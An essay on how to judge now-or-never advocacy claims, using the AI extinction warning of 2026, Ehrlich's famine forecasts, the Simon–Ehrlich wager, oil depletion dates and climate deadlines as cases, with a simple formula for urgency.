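# Skepticism toward now-or-never claims in cause advocacy

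## What is a now-or-never claim, and what is the case against believing one?

A now-or-never claim is a claim that an action will work only, or far better, if people take it before some near date or event. The period in which the action can still work is its window. Population campaigners, environmentalists and critics of particular technologies have all made such claims, and in recent years so have some artificial intelligence developers. Sceptics answer that somebody is always announcing a closing window, that earlier deadlines passed without the predicted disaster, and that the people who make these announcements benefit from them. The dispute matters to anyone with limited money or time, because a true now-or-never claim is a reason to put other work aside.

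Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial on the site Issues & Insights, was one sceptical reply. It opens with quotations from Coxon on AI, the climate activist Greta Thunberg on fossil fuels in 2018, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich on mass starvation in 1970, and later cites President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning about oil. The editorial board wrote that it would be concerned about the newest warning "if we hadn't heard countless predictions" before it.

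The quotations need some correction. Coxon's appears at the top as a flat statement that AI "can kill us all". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could", which reports other people's belief in a possibility. (The board quoted the real sentence a few lines later.) PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that Thunberg was quoting verbatim from an article on a now-defunct site called Grit Post. The article attributed the warning to the Harvard chemist James Anderson. According to Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn't predict the world would end in June 2023*, Anderson called the claim that he had said humanity would be wiped out a "complete fabrication". Carter did say that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s, but the text of the speech at Today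 in Science History makes this conditional on world consumption rising by 5 percent a year ("If it were possible to keep it rising").

Ehrlich's quotation is the most accurate on the list. In a 2000 article in Reason, Ronald Bailey quoted the fuller sentence from an April 1970 interview in *Mademoiselle*, which predicted that the death rate would climb over the coming decade until "at least 100-200 million people per year" were starving. The editorial board shortened the sentence without changing its meaning much. So the list contains one plain dated prediction, one conditional projection, one misattributed ultimatum and one report of what insiders fear.

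### The parts of a claim

A complete now-or-never claim has four elements: a threshold (an event or level that changes the situation), a date by which the threshold will arrive, irreversibility (the action stops working after that date), and a remedy that would work if people adopted it in time.

Coxon's warning has most of these. Fox News's *Special Report* summarised it in one sentence, which The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* reproduced, saying that self-improving AI systems could gain the ability to take over the world before the end of the decade unless developers slow down. The threshold is an AI system able to take over, the date is about 2030, and the remedy is to slow down. The remedy is the least developed part. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not told people what to do. That is a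 little unfair, because the posts as NDTV quoted them mention "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", though only as something that may be needed to prevent a global race.

Extinction is irreversible, but a now-or-never claim also requires that the remedy stop working at the threshold, which needs a separate argument. An advocate of a ban has to explain why people could not impose it a year after the first such system appears. The advocate might answer that the system could by then prevent them. That may be right, and it is the part of the case that a listener should examine, because without it the warning gives a reason to act at some point but not to act first.

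### Deadlines, forecasts and open-ended warnings

In a 1970 interview with Playboy, Ehrlich made three kinds of statement about time. He said air pollution could "very easily" bring massive starvation to the United States within two decades, perhaps within five years. This is a disaster forecast, a prediction that a stated harm will occur by a stated date, though "could" softens it here. He also thought there was some time left, "not much, but enough to turn things around", if people started at once. This is an action deadline, a point after which acting is too late whether or not the harm has appeared, although Ehrlich left the date vague. The ecologist Kenneth Watt gave a more specific one the same month: "about five more years at the outside to do something" (in a passage of Bailey's article that Middleton reprinted). Ehrlich also called a worldwide plague an "eventual certainty" but gave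 no date, which makes the statement an open-ended warning.

Different evidence refutes each kind of claim. Waiting is enough to test a disaster forecast. If the decade ends without the harm, the forecast was wrong, or at least the forecaster was overconfident.

The passing of an action deadline doesn't show whether the claim behind it was true. Watt's five years ran out in 1975, but he could still have been right after a quiet 1975, because he had not said that disaster would strike that year. Refuting him requires showing that measures people began after 1975 worked about as well as earlier ones would have, or that no disaster was on its way in the first place. The Conservative MP Craig Mackinlay confused a deadline for action with a date for disaster when, as Full Fact recorded, he greeted the fifth anniversary of Thunberg's tweet with "Another doomsday prediction - wrong." The five years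 in the tweet were a limit for giving up fossil fuels. The claim was still a bad one, because it had no science behind it.

An open-ended warning gives no deadline, so the passing of a date cannot refute it. An argument that the mechanism does not work can weaken it, and so can a long record without the event, which lowers the estimate of the hazard rate (the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet). If the event is rare, the record has to be very long before it provides much evidence.

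Many real statements mix the types. The biologist George Wald estimated in 1970, again in Middleton's extract, that civilization would end within 15 or 30 years "unless immediate action is taken". Civilization did not end, so either Wald was wrong or people acted, and it takes investigation to find out which. Probabilistic forecasts need similar care. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and observes that 2027 was then about six weeks away. He also reports that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely single year, and that their medians, the years by which they put the chance at one half, were later. The killing in the scenario comes in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count somewhat against the forecasters' timing but leave the later date untested.

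### What shuts a window

A physical window closes when a stock runs out or a natural process passes some point. The standard example is a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming exceeds a chosen level. Every tonne emitted uses up some of the budget, regardless of public opinion. Carter's oil warning was also about a stock running out, but that stock could grow. Proven reserves include only the oil that companies have located and can extract profitably, and exploration adds to them. According to Issues & Insights, US reserves are 28% larger than in 1977.

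A technological window lasts until somebody builds a system or an industry. A contributor to *Urgency in the ITN framework*, a discussion on a forum about charitable priorities, gave the example of octopus farming, which could be far easier to stop while the industry is new than 5 to 10 years later, once it is established. Coxon's window is also technological. Its closing date is hard to predict because it depends on how fast developers work, and a successful campaign to slow them would delay it.

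Political opportunities depend on attention. Fortune (2026) reported that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023, but that this time the message reached more people and the public was more receptive. Advocates can reasonably want to use such a moment, but the same history suggests that such opportunities recur, which makes "never" hard to defend.

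An organisational window closes on a date an institution has chosen, such as the end of a grant round or of a donor's offer to match gifts. Missing it can cause a real loss, but whoever set the date can usually extend it. A listener should check which window an appeal rests on, since a charity can describe a carbon budget when the actual deadline is the end of its financial year.

### Measuring urgency

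Urgency can be defined as the share of an action's value that waiting destroys:

U = (V_now − V_later) / V_now

V_now is the value of acting at once, and V_later is the value of the same action after a stated delay. U is 1 if waiting loses all of the value and 0 if it loses none. It can be negative if waiting makes the action cheaper or better informed.

Suppose a campaign against octopus farming would do 100 units of good today but only 10 in five years, once companies have built farms and hired lobbyists (the numbers are invented). The window has nearly shut by then, and U = (100 − 10)/100 = 0.9. The window narrows more slowly for a programme to replace old boilers that loses 4% of its remaining value with each year of delay. After one year, U is 0.04. After five years, the programme keeps 0.96⁵, or about 82%, of its value, so U is about 0.18. The length of the delay must always be stated,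 because the same programme looks more than four times as urgent over five years as over one.

The loss from waiting is U multiplied by V_now, so high urgency alone does not determine which job to do first. If the boiler programme is worth 1,000 units, delaying it for five years loses about 185, while delaying the octopus campaign loses 90, so someone who can do both in turn should start with the boilers. If the boilers are worth only 400 units, the delay loses about 74 and the octopus campaign should go first.

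Usually nobody knows whether a window will close during the delay. Let p be the probability that it does, and r the fraction of the value that late action would keep if it does. If waiting does no other damage, V_later is V_now × (1 − p + pr), and the formula reduces to U = p(1 − r). With a 20% chance of closure and a quarter of the value surviving, urgency is 0.15. In a full now-or-never claim, p is near 1 and r is near 0, and a sceptic may dispute either number.

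The probability of the harm is separate from the urgency of acting on it. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told readers of the Coxon thread that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. At that probability, urgency could be high if the only workable remedies must be in place soon, or low if the remedies would work as well in four years.

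### The missing term in cause scoring

People who compare causes systematically might seem to have a check on all this. The best-known method in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and careers, scores each problem by importance, tractability and neglectedness. EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits the method to Holden Karnofsky, around 2013, and its formal version to Owen Cotton-Barratt in late 2014:

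- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and leaves good done per extra person or dollar. The formula doesn't include time, so two problems can have identical scores even if people will still be able to work on only one of them in 2050.

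80,000 Hours concedes part of the gap in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It says it has no general way to allow for problems that will attract much more effort in future, though users can try to consider where resources are heading. When someone raised the gap in *Urgency in the ITN framework*, one reply put urgency under importance, another under tractability, and a third under a version of neglectedness that counts the resources others will otherwise spend later. The third seems the most promising, since a problem that can wait will probably find other helpers. But it covers only part of U, because the chance to solve a problem can pass however many people later work on it.

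Advocates tend to present a cause's score and then argue separately that time is short. The scoring does not test that second claim. If an advocate has already raised the tractability score because the industry is young, then arguing for urgency on the same grounds counts the same window of opportunity twice.

### The sceptic's argument

With the terms in place, the case in the editorial can be set out as premises.

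1. Now-or-never claims are common, and advocates make them for many unrelated causes.
2. Past claims of this kind failed.
3. The people who make them gain by doing so, whether or not the claims are true.

Other writers have relied on one premise or another. The summary of The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) states that dire predictions accompany "every so-called dangerous advance", which is the most extreme form of the first premise. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. This claim is broader than the second premise because it also covers predictions of success. On the third premise, Axios reported critics' view that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them.

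The first premise is hard to dispute, but many causes can have real deadlines at once. The second depends on what "failed" means, and the editorial board's list treats a forecast, an ultimatum and a conditional projection as the same kind of miss. Because the list includes only misses, it also cannot show how often such claims come true. The third premise fits some speakers better than others. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested, so a higher share price would not have paid him, though he did gain a very large audience. Where the motive is real, it makes the claim weak evidence but does not make it false, because a person who would say the same thing either way gives the listener no information about whether it is true.

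People draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from these premises. The strong conclusion is to ignore now-or-never claims. The editorial board comes close to this when they say they would be concerned if they had not heard so many earlier predictions, and Andrew Doyle described the same reaction as a "natural instinct" in a public jaded by climate alarms. The weak conclusion is to discount such claims and ask for more evidence than usual. In *The doomers were right*, Algon33 wrote out the sceptic's speech before answering it, and the speech ends with a version of the weak conclusion, that people should be "extremely wary" when someone calls for a halt to a new technology.

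Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed that his own side had used an argument of the same form. The computer scientist Stuart Russell liked to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story reminds people that confident experts can be wrong, but it doesn't prove that superintelligent AI is possible. Similarly, past false alarms show that alarmed people can be mistaken, and a long enough run of them may show that such people usually are, but they cannot show that the next alarm is false whatever evidence comes with it.

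A listener who heavily discounts a now-or-never claim may still have a reason to act. If the listener cuts the claim's probability to 1 in 20, and the loss from ignoring a true claim is a hundred times the cost of the remedy, the expected loss from ignoring the claim is still five times that cost. Advocates can abuse this arithmetic by naming an ever larger loss, so a sceptic who accepts only the weak conclusion should ask for evidence about the size of the harm and the effect of the remedy, as well as the deadline.

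## What became of the famine and shortage deadlines?

Many sceptics' lists include food forecasts from the late 1960s, two of which gave checkable dates. William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, put theirs in the title of their 1967 book, *Famine 1975!* They expected that from 1975 the United States would be unable to feed the "hungry nations" in addition to its own people and paying customers. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* of October 1968, they also assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would supply no significant quantities of food.

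The Paddocks wanted Washington to apply triage, the method army doctors use to sort the wounded when they cannot treat everyone. They argued that India, Egypt and Haiti were beyond saving and should get nothing, that Libya and the Gambia could survive without help, and that food should go to countries such as Pakistan and Tunisia. The brothers knew that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug was developing high-yielding wheat but, as The PorPor Books Blog recounts, they thought it would not be enough to save India.

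Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, saw "no rational choice" except some form of the Paddocks' plan. The book opens by forecasting, without qualification, that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Later in the book, Ehrlich was less sure. He found the scale of the famines hard to guess, wrote that the outcome would "probably" be clear within nine years, and labelled three scenarios of war, plague and hunger "just possibilities, not predictions". In public he dropped most of these hedges. According to Air & Space's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, he told CBS News in 1970 that "the end" would come within 15 years, meaning an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity.

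Ehrlich thought the deadline for preventing the famines he predicted for the 1970s had already passed, and that people could only prevent worse ones later. His defenders therefore cannot explain the absence of the predicted famines by saying that people acted to prevent them, because he had forecast that no action could.

### The recorded deaths

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) is a catalogue of famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. Its entries from 1970 onwards, grouped by the decade in which each famine began, add up as follows. (The 1970s row includes a famine in the Sahel that began in 1969, and several recent figures are minimums.)

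| Decade | Deaths | Deadliest famine |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3.3 million | Bangladesh, 1974 (1.5 million) |
| 1980s | 1.6 million | Ethiopia, 1983–85 (800,000) |
| 1990s | 1.1 million | North Korea, 1995–97 (330,000) |
| 2000s | 0.3 million | Darfur, 2003–05 (200,000) |
| 2010s | 1.3 million | Nigeria, 2016–19 (340,000) |
| 2020–24 | 1.0 million | Central African Republic, 2020–23 (553,000) |

"Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so the forecast for the 1970s was too high by a factor of about 60. The economist Stephen Devereux's count for the decade, which Air & Space cites, is four to five million, which lowers the factor to between 40 and 50. Methods for estimating African famine deaths from the 1970s to the 1990s were often no better than those of a century earlier, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025). The data are therefore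 poor, but no plausible undercount would close a gap this large.

Ehrlich expected famine to kill more people in one decade than it had in the previous hundred years. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts deaths in great famines between 1870 and 1970 at about 130 million. The worst famine on record, in China, had ended about six years before his book appeared. Outsiders could not have known this, because the Chinese authorities denied the famine and did not release the population data until the 1980s.

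India, which the Paddocks would have left to starve, has no entry in the catalogue after the Bengal famine of 1942–44. That may be slightly generous, because Our World in Data (2017) describes a dispute over the effects of the 1972–73 drought in Maharashtra. The economist Jean Drèze held that the authorities plainly averted famine, largely through public works that employed up to 5 million people, while the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated 130,000 excess deaths. Even 130,000 deaths would be far fewer than the Paddocks expected.

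### Why the food did not run out

Ehrlich's estimate of population growth was accurate. He gave the world's doubling time as 37 years, which implies growth from 3.5 billion people in 1968 to 3.5 × 2^(12/37), or about 4.4 billion, in 1980. The actual figure was very close to that. So the 1970s passed without the predicted famines because his forecast was wrong about food, not because fertility fell.

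Louis Bean, one of the experts Ehrlich quoted, thought that India's grain harvest of 93 to 95 million tons in 1967–68 was a maximum, and gave two-to-one odds that output over the next two or three years would stay between 88 and 96 million. But India harvested about 108 million tons in 1970–71. Ehrlich also mocked an Indian diplomat's hope of self-sufficiency by 1971. He mentioned the new wheat and rice varieties as a hopeful sign, but wrote that nobody could yet evaluate their potential. That was fair in 1968, but it is hard to reconcile with his prologue's claim that the battle was already lost.

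Better trade and transport also did much to reduce famine deaths. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) compares two famines in northern China under similar weather, one in the 1870s that killed 9 to 13 million people and one in the 1920s that killed half a million. Better transport was an important reason for the lower toll, because it let relief arrive promptly. A poor harvest in one district does less harm if merchants or governments can bring in grain from another.

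Most famines in the 1970s were not caused by population growing faster than harvests, the cause Ehrlich described. Khmer Rouge policy caused the famine in Cambodia. In Bangladesh in 1974, floods and panic buying drove up the price of rice, although food available per person had not fallen, and the United States cut off food aid. Ehrlich's theory would not have predicted either famine.

Still, the pessimists had some reason for confidence in the early 1970s. World grain reserves, counting idle American cropland, fell from the equivalent of 105 days' consumption in 1961 to 55 days in 1973 and 31 in 1976. Alan Berg of the World Bank accepted in *Fear of Trying* (1975), his draft reply to the triage argument, that there had been warning signals about food and population for at least a decade. The forecasts were wrong, but the error was less serious because the danger was real.

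Falling fertility mattered later. Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have a little over two today. A historian writing in The Conversation, who is sympathetic to Ehrlich on other points, agrees that fertility fell further than Ehrlich anticipated. This decline is the main reason the further population doublings that his longer-range warnings depended on are no longer expected.

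### Borlaug's three decades

Borlaug shared much of Ehrlich's worry about population but made a much better forecast. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 for the wheat the Paddocks had thought inadequate. In his lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), he reported that India's wheat harvest had risen from 12.3 million tons in 1964–65 to 20 million in 1970. He said the new methods, if farmers and governments adopted them fully, could provide enough food for the next three decades, but the success would not last unless people also curbed population growth. In his *Acceptance Speech* (1970), he likewise said that those working to increase food production and those working to control population could win only "temporary skirmishes" unless they joined forces.

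This is also a claim about a closing window. Unlike Ehrlich's, it includes the length of the reprieve, the conditions for getting it, and the reason it would end, so events could correct it piece by piece. Borlaug revised the claim himself in Oslo when the three decades were up. In *The Green Revolution Revisited and the Road Ahead* (2000), he recalled the earlier limit and judged that the world now had the technology, available or well advanced in research, to feed 10 billion people. He saw the question as whether farmers would be allowed to use it. Replacing an expired deadline with a later one is often a bad sign, but Borlaug restated the old forecast and explained what had changed.

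### The metals wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on scarcity. Simon believed that raw materials would get cheaper in the long run because high prices lead people to find more of a resource or a substitute for it. He let Ehrlich choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period starting in September 1980.

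Simon and Ehrlich bet on the price of a notional basket containing $200 of each metal, worth $1,000 in total at 1980 prices. If the basket cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The terms favoured Ehrlich, because he could not lose more than $1,000 while Simon's possible loss had no limit. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, as Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* recounts. The basket had lost nearly 58% of its real value over the decade, while the world's population had grown by more than 800 million.

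Later work makes the result look less decisive. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) ran the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham pointed out that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. The starting date helped Simon because prices were high in 1980, after a decade of commodity booms, and a deep recession followed.

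Simon's win is some evidence against Ehrlich's view, but much weaker evidence than you might expect from the wager's fame. Suppose Simon would win such a bet four times in ten if metal prices kept behaving as they had over the century, and two times in ten (a guess) if serious scarcity were approaching. His win is then twice as likely without the scarcity as with it, so a person who thought the two views equally probable in 1980 should have given Ehrlich's a probability of one in three by 1990.

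Winning most of the bets in the re-analysis doesn't establish that metals grow scarcer over time. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine of their years, so a century of prices contains only about ten separate decades. The wager counts against Ehrlich's wider belief that the world was running short of materials, but the price of a metal such as tungsten has little to do with whether people starve. The mortality record is much stronger evidence against the famine forecast than the cheque that some critics cite.

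### Oil

Oil depletion dates failed for a similar reason to the food forecasts, and the arithmetic behind one famous set is simple. If known reserves would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction r each year, they will last

T = ln(1 + rS) / r

years. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome by Donella Meadows and colleagues, gave oil 31 years at constant use and 3.9% annual growth. The formula then gives about 20 years, or exhaustion around 1992. Multiplying reserves by five extends this only to 50 years, and this was the lesson about exponential growth that the report's authors wanted to teach. They warned that real availability would depend on more than these indices, but many readers took the 20 years as a forecast.

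The forecast assumed that oil reserves would stay fixed and that consumption would grow 3.9% a year. But companies found more oil, and consumption grew far more slowly after the price rises of 1973 and 1979. Carter's 1977 warning relied on similar assumptions, so it had the same weakness.

Forecasts of a peak in oil production did better for a while. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American output would peak by about 1970, and it did peak that year. Shale drilling then pushed output above that record in 2018. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère forecast in 1998 that world production of conventional oil would start to decline within about ten years, and shale again kept total production rising. Hubbert's forecast is a difficult example for both advocates and skeptics, because it looked right for more than 40 years but turned out to depend on the drilling methods of its time.

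### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich never accepted that the record had refuted him. He told Air & Space that critics kept quoting his scenarios as predictions, and that he would leave them out if he could write the book again. This is a good answer to anyone who quotes the scenarios, but it doesn't apply to the prologue, which is not a scenario. He also pointed out, correctly, that famines did occur in the 1970s, but he had forecast their scale too.

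Ehrlich also argued that better harvests had only postponed disaster. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and his wife Anne, who had co-written the original, held that its basic message was even more important than forty years earlier. Nobody can rule this out, but the claim had changed from a forecast of disaster in a named decade to a warning with no date, and evidence for the warning would not make the forecast correct.

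Ehrlich died in March 2026, and the obituaries reopened the argument. In *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* (2026), Steve Hansch of World Hunger Education Service accused critics of pretending that the famines after the book, and more than 300 million deaths of young children from malnutrition, had not happened. Any account that counts only famines seriously errs by omitting these deaths, but they average about 5 million a year over 58 years. Ehrlich put starvation deaths in 1968 at 3.5 million or more and called that a "mere handful" compared with what was coming within a decade or so. Chronic hunger kept killing people on roughly the scale he gave for 1968, while the population more than doubled.

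Hansch also credits the warnings with helping to bring about the Famine Early Warning System, which the American government set up in the 1980s, though the 1984–85 famines in Ethiopia and Sudan were a more immediate reason for it. It is harder to tell whether alarm in general helped prevent hunger, but even if it did, a forecast that hunger could not be prevented would still be wrong.

Reason's obituary of Ehrlich pointed out in reply that the world death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The first decline is more damaging to Ehrlich, because he had written that nothing could stop the death rate from rising. Reason goes too far in calling him "never right", given how well his population figures held up.

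### What governments did in the meantime

In the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich addressed the possibility that he was wrong with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a believer loses nothing if there is no God. His version implies that a false alarm does no harm. He wrote that action would save the world if he was right, and that if he was wrong, "people will still be better fed, better housed, and happier".

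The same book gives grounds for the objection, because in it Ehrlich called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". When an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought Washington should have pressed India to go ahead and should have sent helicopters, doctors and surgical instruments, which he called "coercion in a good cause".

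India came close to making sterilisation compulsory. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, which suspended civil liberties and lasted until March 1977. Her son Sanjay pushed a mass sterilisation campaign. In many states people had to accept the operation to get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or a pay rise, and teachers could expel pupils whose parents refused. Doctors performed about 2.6 million sterilisations in the financial year 1975–76 and more than 8 million in 1976–77. (Air & Space dates the 8 million to 1975 alone, a year too early.) The next government's inquiry, the Shah Commission, recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, had welcomed the campaign, saying that "at long last" India was dealing effectively with its population problem.

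Writers disagree about how much the warnings were to blame for this. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* for *Nature*, says the Ehrlichs' work encouraged both India's sterilisation programmes and China's one-child policy, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. Air & Space blames a wider wave of alarm to which Ehrlich contributed, and notes that he did not advocate the programmes' brutality. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), divides responsibility among foundations, UN agencies, Western governments and India's own planners, many of whom were at work long before 1968.

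The wider explanation fits the dates better. India had an official family planning programme from the early 1950s. President Lyndon Johnson held back wheat in 1966 to make the Indian government take population control more seriously, and Chandrasekhar made his proposal before Ehrlich's book existed. So *The Population Bomb* cannot have started the policy, and the suspension of civil liberties did more than any book to make force possible. The belief that time had run out still contributed to the coercion, because it gave officials and foreign lenders a reason to treat consent as an unacceptable delay. Ehrlich had told his readers to expect "many apparently brutal and heartless decisions".

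The campaign did badly even as population policy. Anger over it helped remove Gandhi from office in the March 1977 election, and the following year the number of sterilisations in India fell below one million, lower than before the emergency began.

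## What became of the climate deadlines?

The famine and oil dates failed mainly because harvests and reserves grew faster than forecasters expected. Climate deadlines are harder to judge because the people who set them were right that the world was warming, and many of their dates were deadlines for acting, which can pass without any visible event.

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970, including some by Paul Ehrlich. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 (61%) had passed without the predicted catastrophe. According to their university's announcement, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the 11 predictions from before 2000 placed the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 later ones placed it 21 years ahead. About 43% of the predictions did not mention uncertainty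 over the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in fewer than half of theirs. Rode and Fischbeck also counted search results and found that forecasts that did not mention uncertainty were more visible online.

The announcement says only that the two researchers "collected" the 79 predictions, and the abstract calls them "a set of forecasts". Neither explains how they were chosen. The researchers were looking for apocalyptic predictions, so the count doesn't measure the accuracy of ordinary climate forecasts, such as those of temperature. If they found most of the predictions by searching, they probably included too many confident ones, which are easier to find. In that case, the 43% may be too high for climate warnings in general.

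The steady 20-year horizon is also weaker evidence than it looks. At least 37 of the 68 later predictions must have expired by the end of 2020, even if all 11 early ones had. A prediction made after 2000 that expired by 2020 looked at most 20 years ahead, so more than half of the later group had horizons below the group's average, which some distant dates pulled up. Different people made these predictions, and one group has only 11 members, so the similar averages don't show that anybody kept moving a date. Individual cases are needed to show that, and Rode gave the example of the then Prince Charles, who warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and set a new date when the old one expired.

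That warning was an action deadline, however, so its expiry alone could not prove it wrong. The announcement counts every expired prediction as a failure. Rode himself also pointed out that people can only ever observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing, because nobody would be left to see it come true. This applies to forecasts of extinction, but many people would witness an ecosystem collapse or a flooded city, so a long run of failed forecasts of that kind does count against the forecasters.

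### The hundred-month clock

On 1 August 2008 Andrew Simms and the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, announced that the world had 100 months to avoid climate disaster. They started a countdown clock, which ran out on 1 December 2016. A few days later the geographer Mike Hulme asked what exactly it was now too late for (Hulme (2016), in *Deadline-ism*).

The campaign had said that by the final date "we could reach a tipping point for the beginnings of runaway climate change". A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which some part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. Because the campaign said only that the "beginnings" of runaway warming "could" occur, an uneventful December did not disprove its claim, since such warming might begin without anyone noticing. Hulme wrote that the world had certainly not passed a tipping point that week, but he could not have been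 certain of this if, as he also wrote, nobody is able to know when such points are reached.

His other objection is easier to check. He denied that the deadline marked the point at which staying below 2°C of warming stopped being "likely". Ten years later, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) described a path, with stringent cuts from 2025, that has a 66% chance of holding peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C. Climate scientists conventionally call a chance of 66% or more "likely". Governments are far from following that path, but the clock was supposed to show when such paths would cease to exist, and on UNEP's modelling it was wrong by at least nine years.

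Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, had already spoken in October 2006 of "a window of only 10-15 years". By the time the clock stopped, Hulme could list an Austrian research institute's requirement that emissions fall after 2020, the climatologist Michael Mann's calculation that warming would reach 2°C by 2036, and a 2050 deadline from Prince Charles. He treated them all as examples of the same habit. But Mann's differs from the others because it gives the year in which a measurable quantity will reach a stated level if the world burns fossil fuels at the current rate, so people will be able to check it.

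### Three years to safeguard the climate

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments pledged to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the agreement as head of the UN's climate secretariat, published an appeal in *Nature* in June 2017 with five co-authors and more than 60 co-signatories. They warned that the world had three years to start reducing emissions, because the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising beyond 2020 or even stayed level.

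Unusually, they also listed what had to happen by 2020. When the three years ended, environmental law researcher Jesse Reynolds looked up the latest figures for his Legal Planet article *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020).

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| No approvals of coal plants beyond 2020 | 68 gigawatts of new capacity in 2019, with more under construction |
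| Electric vehicles make up 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities bring 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% had a renovation of any kind (2019) |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
| Green bond market of more than $810 billion | Perhaps $255 billion (2019) |

Reynolds found that the world had met none of the specific targets. Emissions fell in 2020, but only because of the pandemic, and he correctly expected them to recover. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), UNEP estimates that greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and had grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016.

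By the appeal's own terms, the Paris goals should now be almost out of reach. That was about right for 1.5°C but too gloomy for the weaker goal, at least on paper, since UNEP still has a path in which warming peaks well below 2°C. The individual targets have also had more mixed results since Reynolds checked them. Guterres told the November 2026 climate conference that nearly one in three cars sold that year would be electric (*Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, 2026). So the world missed the 15% target for 2020 by a wide margin and then went well past it, though the carbon dioxide that petrol cars emitted in the meantime is still warming the planet.

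### How a pathway became a date for catastrophe

The most famous climate deadline, the "12 years" of 2018, came out of a special report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, but the IPCC never set it. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) and *Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021) trace how it developed.

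1. In a 1992 treaty, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They did not say how much was dangerous.
2. From the mid-1990s policymakers increasingly used 2°C of warming as the limit. The Paris Agreement added 1.5°C, which at the time seemed more of an aspiration.
3. Scientists found that peak temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. A temperature limit could therefore be turned into a carbon budget.
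4. Researchers then converted the limit into time. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that warming, then about 1°C, would reach 1.5°C around 2040 if it continued at the current rate, with a likely range of 2030 to 2052. That is 12 to 34 years from 2018.
5. The IPCC also described what it would take to hold warming to 1.5°C. Carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, and reach net zero around 2050.
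6. *The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN".
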